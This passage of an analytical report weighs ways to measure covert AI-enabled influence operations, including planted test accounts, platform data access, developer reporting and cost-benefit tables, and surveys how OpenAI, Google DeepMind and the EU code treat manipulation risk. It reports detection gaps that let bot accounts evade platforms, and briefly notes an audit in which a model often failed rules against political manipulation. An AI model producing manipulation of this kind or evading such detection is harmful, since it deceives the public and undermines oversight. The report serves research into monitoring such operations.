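The slanted assistant that Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, just inside the middle band. Without bands fixed in advance, the two sides could disagree about whether that result counts as an effect. A trial of fake accounts would test the claim more directly than another trial of a slanted assistant, but it is harder to run with participants' consent.

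The audit could lower an estimate the most. If it found nothing, an estimate of 10% for reach would fall to about 3%. This assumes that the audit's 70% chance of finding a very large operation was measured. If the chance were really only 20%, the same empty result would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

### Measuring *d* with planted accounts

Researchers can measure the detection probability *d* directly by planting test operations and counting how many of them investigators find. Several groups have tried parts of this.

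In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues tested eight platforms, including X, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit. They opened the accounts by hand, then had a program log in and post text and images from OpenAI's models. They checked the posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024 and concluded that all eight platforms had failed to detect and prevent the bots. If this counts as no detections in eight trials, the true detection rate over those seven weeks could still be as high as 31%. The bots also did little that a platform could detect. On X the program wrote a simple test post, and on Reddit it posted in a private forum the researchers had created. The study is evidence that one quiet automated account can go undetected, but a coordinated campaign leaves more traces.

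The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, buys fake engagement and counts how much of it the platforms remove. In its 2019 test, it spent €300 on about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers, and four in five were still online four weeks later. It also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% of those were still active three weeks later.

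NATO StratCom COE published its latest results in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, the centre bought over 100,000 units of engagement on seven platforms in autumn 2025 for about €252. Most platforms left the majority of the fake accounts and engagement active after four weeks, but the Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts. The price per unit was less than half the 2019 price, although the mix of likes, views and comments may have differed. Repeating this kind of test is the best way to learn whether detection is improving, but it measures removal, whereas *d* is the chance of public exposure. A platform can remove accounts without telling anyone, and the Zurich experiment on Reddit showed that an operation can survive after losing most of its accounts.

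A better design would therefore plant whole operations of several accounts each. An outside body would hold a sealed list of them, and the researchers would record who found each one, when, and whether the finder made it public. Planting more operations would make the estimate of *d* more precise. If investigators found 8 of 20, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. If they found 40 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 30% and 50%.

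The planted operations should also differ in how carefully they hide. For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), researchers bought Facebook likes from four sellers and checked a month later how many of the accounts Facebook had closed. The seller whose accounts imitated ordinary users had lost 1, and the other three had lost 9, 20 and 44. A single average for *d* would obscure this difference.

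Archived data allow the same test without exposing anyone, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis showed with Telegram messages. When each channel in a campaign posted its message only once a day, at most one of the ten channels that their best method ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the method had to wrongly flag 17% of ordinary channels. It flagged about 30% of the ordinary channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and none of the Israeli ones. Tests on archived data measure false alarms as well as detection, which live tests rarely do, but they can't show whether anyone at a platform would have been looking.

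Live tests have ethical limits. The Zurich team used its accounts to argue with people who had not agreed to take part. Radivojevic and colleagues avoided spam, misleading content and contact with other users, but they still gave false names to Meta's platforms, which require real ones. Buying fake engagement also gives money, however little, to the industry that sells it.

Tests can stay within these limits if the audience is made up of volunteers who know that some posts in their feeds over the next few months will be tests. The posts can concern invented products or places, so nobody forms a false belief about politics. A platform's management can agree to the test without telling its investigators, as companies do when they hire people to test their computer security. An ethics board should approve the plan, and the researchers should remove everything at the end and publish what they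 did. These precautions make the test less realistic. Investigators may overlook a planted campaign because it is harmless, so the result is likely to underestimate *d* for a campaign that attacks a real candidate.

### What outsiders can get, and what they can't

Platforms hold the audience figures needed for several of these tests. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers who study risks such as effects on elections request non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed procedure for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher could ask how many real users saw an exposed operation's posts, and whether they saw them once or daily.

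The law is less useful for finding unknown operations, because researchers have to describe the data they need when they request it. It also doesn't cover text that an operator generates on a private computer. Some platforms have resisted giving researchers even public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

AI developers mostly publish individual cases, but yearly totals would be more informative. Each company could report how many influence operations it stopped, how many fell into each Breakout category, how many came from outside tips, and how many it wrote up. OpenAI's count for 2024 came closest to this. With the full totals, readers could correct for how companies choose which cases to publish. If two companies compared complete lists of operations and marked which ones came from tips, they could also estimate how many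 both had missed. Yearly totals would reveal far less than the detailed case reports that companies already publish, even if they gave operators some help in judging their risk of being caught.

People can also donate their chatbot conversations. Bode and Groome describe how Jonathan Nagler of New York University used donated ChatGPT logs and a set of Grok queries to measure how often people ask political questions. Finding planted claims in the answers would take up to about 200,000 conversations, which a panel of 2,000 people each having ten conversations a week would produce in ten weeks. Panel members could also answer opinion surveys, so researchers could link the answers they received from a chatbot to what they later believed. But people who donate their logs may avoid sensitive subjects or differ from other users in their politics, so researchers would need to record who declined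 to take part.

### Which test to run first

One way to compare tests is by how far each would move an estimate on average, per euro. If *p* is the present estimate, *a* the chance of a positive result if the claim is true, and *b* the chance of one if it is false, the average movement is

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*)

A reader who gave wide reach a 30% chance, and who thinks *d* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, would be at 16% after two years of silence. An audit with *a* = 70% and *b* = 2% would move this estimate by an average of 2 × 0.16 × 0.84 × 0.68, or about 18 percentage points. If the audit costs €3 million, that is about 6 points per million euros.

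A study with planted operations can show how much weight to give the absence of detections, though it can't find a real operation. If it found that *d* is 0.3, the reader's estimate would rise to 23%, and if it found 0.8, the estimate would fall to 8%. The estimate would move by 7.5 points on average. At a cost of €200,000, that is about 38 points per million euros, six times as many as the audit. The costs are invented, and harmless test operations would settle only part of the uncertainty about highly effective ones. But even if the study moved the estimate only a quarter as far, it would yield about 9 points per million euros, still more than the audit.

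The order below is a judgement based on the same reasoning.

| Rank | Test | Why it stands there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers publish yearly totals | They already have the counts, so the cost is small |
| 2 | Planted operations | Cheap, and they change the value of all past and future silence |
| 3 | A field trial with follow-up after months | Moderately expensive, but little else measures effect |
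| 4 | A panel of donated chatbot logs | Shows exposure to planted claims, but little about fake accounts |
| 5 | A full audit with platform data | Most informative, but expensive and dependent on the platforms |

Leaks and breakouts have no place in the ranking because nobody can order one. Writing down their likelihood ratios costs nothing, however.

### Acting on a 5% probability

The right response to a low estimate also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Suppose covert mass persuasion would do €1,000 million of harm. Monitoring, which includes investigators and planted tests, costs €10 million and prevents 40% of the harm. Restriction, such as barring chatbots from political subjects or checking every user's identity, costs €100 million, mostly in lost legitimate use, and prevents 70%. The table shows the expected loss in millions of euros, including the cost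 of the policy.

| Probability of the harm | Do nothing | Monitor | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16 | 103 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 115 |
| 30% | 300 | 190 | 190 |
| 50% | 500 | 310 | 250 |

At a probability of 5%, monitoring costs 10 and leaves an expected harm of 0.05 × 600 = 30, for a total of 40. Doing nothing leaves an expected harm of 50. Restriction costs 100, so it is worse than doing nothing even if it prevents all the harm.

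With these numbers, monitoring is the best choice between 2.5% and 30%. The middle estimates of the ledger's sceptical and alarmed readers run from 4% to 29%, so both could support monitoring even though they disagree about the facts. They might still disagree about the size of the harm. If it were ten times as large, restriction would become the best choice above 3%.

The same figures limit how much a test can be worth. With a perfect test, a government could restrict if the harm is real and do nothing otherwise. If the probability of harm is 5%, the expected loss would be 0.05 × €400 million = €20 million. That is €20 million less than with monitoring, so a test is worth at most €20 million. At 30%, where the choice between monitoring and restriction is closest, the limit is €70 million. Real tests are worth less, but these sums are large compared with the price of a study with planted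 accounts.

### How present rules treat the risk

Before releasing a model, OpenAI used to assess how well it could persuade or manipulate people. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its challenges needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

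*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports several reactions to the update. One safety researcher at another organisation thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the risk of persuasion, because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a weapons or hacking threat. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects AI fakes, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that the change ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their models got closer to posing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unconvincing.

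OpenAI's case is strongest on severity, at least by its own definition. A campaign that decided an election would probably not kill thousands of people directly, although the government it put in power might. Newer evidence on measurement is mixed. Researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people, but those results predict ordinary use poorly. A test before release would also measure only persuasiveness, while the total effect depends more on exposure. The greater weakness of OpenAI's approach is that it can investigate misuse only on its own services.

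Persuasion is still subject to OpenAI's other rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the November 2026 version left these prohibitions unchanged. But models don't always follow the rules. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

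According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August for a different reason, the hacking abilities of its new model, Astra. The company was still applying the framework in September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. It calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model. It reasons that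 the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself, so stricter measures would not be worth the lost innovation.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the research behind Google's tests, nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The models' success in one field did not predict success in another, and they were least effective on health. This is a reason to test each field separately and to doubt any single score for persuasiveness. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The threshold concerns people who talk to the model directly, so it would miss a model that only writes articles and comments for fake accounts, as in most of the operations that companies have caught.

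The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more on manipulation than either company's framework. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess the risks of harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. An earlier draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, which some members of the European Parliament criticised. A duty that applies to all signatories removes some of the competitive pressure to skip the tests. The argument against it is that a broad definition of risk burdens developers and could delay models that pose little danger.

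The code is voluntary. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafting chairs describe it as one way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, and Meta has refused. So in Europe, OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework leaves out. Signatories send their assessments to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outside researchers may therefore never see the results.
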